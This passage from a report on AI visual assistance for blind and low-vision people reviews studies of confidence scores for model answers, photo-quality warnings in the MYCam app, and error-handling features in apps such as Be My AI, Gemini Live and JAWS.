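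When people judged answers to multiple-choice questions about ordinary photos, seeing this combined score raised their accuracy by 11.1 percentage points. They believed fewer wrong answers and also rejected fewer right ones, the latter by 5.3 points, so the scores did more than make people suspicious. The experiment by Chen and colleagues lacks this evidence.

He and colleagues also showed people the same numbers under different names, including "AI confidence". The name made almost no difference. People did better when the numbers matched the model's real accuracy more closely. Together with the small effects in the Twitter experiment, this suggests that developers should focus more on making the score accurate than on how they phrase it.

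The scores may work less well on blind people's own photos, where BLV people need them most. The workers' judgements improved on questions about these photos too. But in a separate check on 500 such questions, GPT-4o's right answers got slightly lower combined scores than its wrong ones, though the difference could be due to chance. He and colleagues mainly blame the answer key, which marks some valid answers as wrong. They may be right, but there is still little evidence that the scores can separate a strong model's right answers from its wrong ones on these photos.

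No published experiment has tested the scores with blind and low-vision people. Scoring each answer would take several extra model calls and give the user more to listen to. The checker also uses the same photo, so if the label is blurred, it may confirm the word the first model guessed.

### Asking for a better photo

Retaking a faulty photo could prevent more errors than any of these methods helps people catch. In the product test described earlier, GPT-4.1 failed on 25% of faulty photos but fewer than 2% of good ones. Some of the faulty photos may have shown harder products, so retaking them might not lower the failure rate that far. A retake still seems worth a few seconds if the app can tell the user what to change.

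*Blind Users Accessing Their Training Images in Teachable Object Recognizers* (Hong, Gandhi and colleagues, 2022) tested warnings of this kind in MYCam, an app that users teach to recognize their own belongings. Twelve blind people took 30 photos each of Fritos, Cheetos and Lay's. After each photo, the app told them if it detected blur, a hand in the picture, or an object that was cut off or too small. The participants' ages and levels of sight match those of the people in the grocery study, so they were probably the same 12.

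The share of photos that cut off part of the packet fell from about 56% at the start to 37% by the last photo. The study had no comparison group without warnings, so practice may explain some or all of the improvement. The app could tell users that a packet was cut off, but not which way to move the phone.

The warnings were also unreliable. Their correlations with a researcher's inspection of the photos ranged from 0.23 to 0.57, where 1 would be a perfect match. Participants took an average of 144 seconds over each set of 30 photos, compared with 65 seconds in an earlier study of a similar task, and many found the process tedious. Someone identifying one tin would hear only a warning or two, so the burden would be smaller, but a false warning would still make them retake a good photo.

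### What people can use now

By late 2026, mainstream apps mostly addressed errors by helping users take a better photo or ask a person. Be My AI can prompt users for a better photo, and they can also turn to a volunteer. Guided Vision, which Google added to Gemini Live in October 2026, goes further than MYCam did by giving directions for moving the camera. Neither feature shows which claim in a fluent answer is doubtful. Chen and colleagues wrote in 2025 that AI access tools had no way to tell users about their errors, and it isn't clear that any major app has since added a confidence score or a summary of disagreements.

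JAWS comes closest to showing users where models disagree. It can fetch descriptions from two models, but users still have to find the differences themselves. They could paste both into a chatbot and ask where the descriptions conflict, which would roughly imitate the summary that most of Chen and colleagues' participants liked best. That might be worth an extra minute for a dosage or a tax form, though calling someone who can see the page would still catch errors that both models share.
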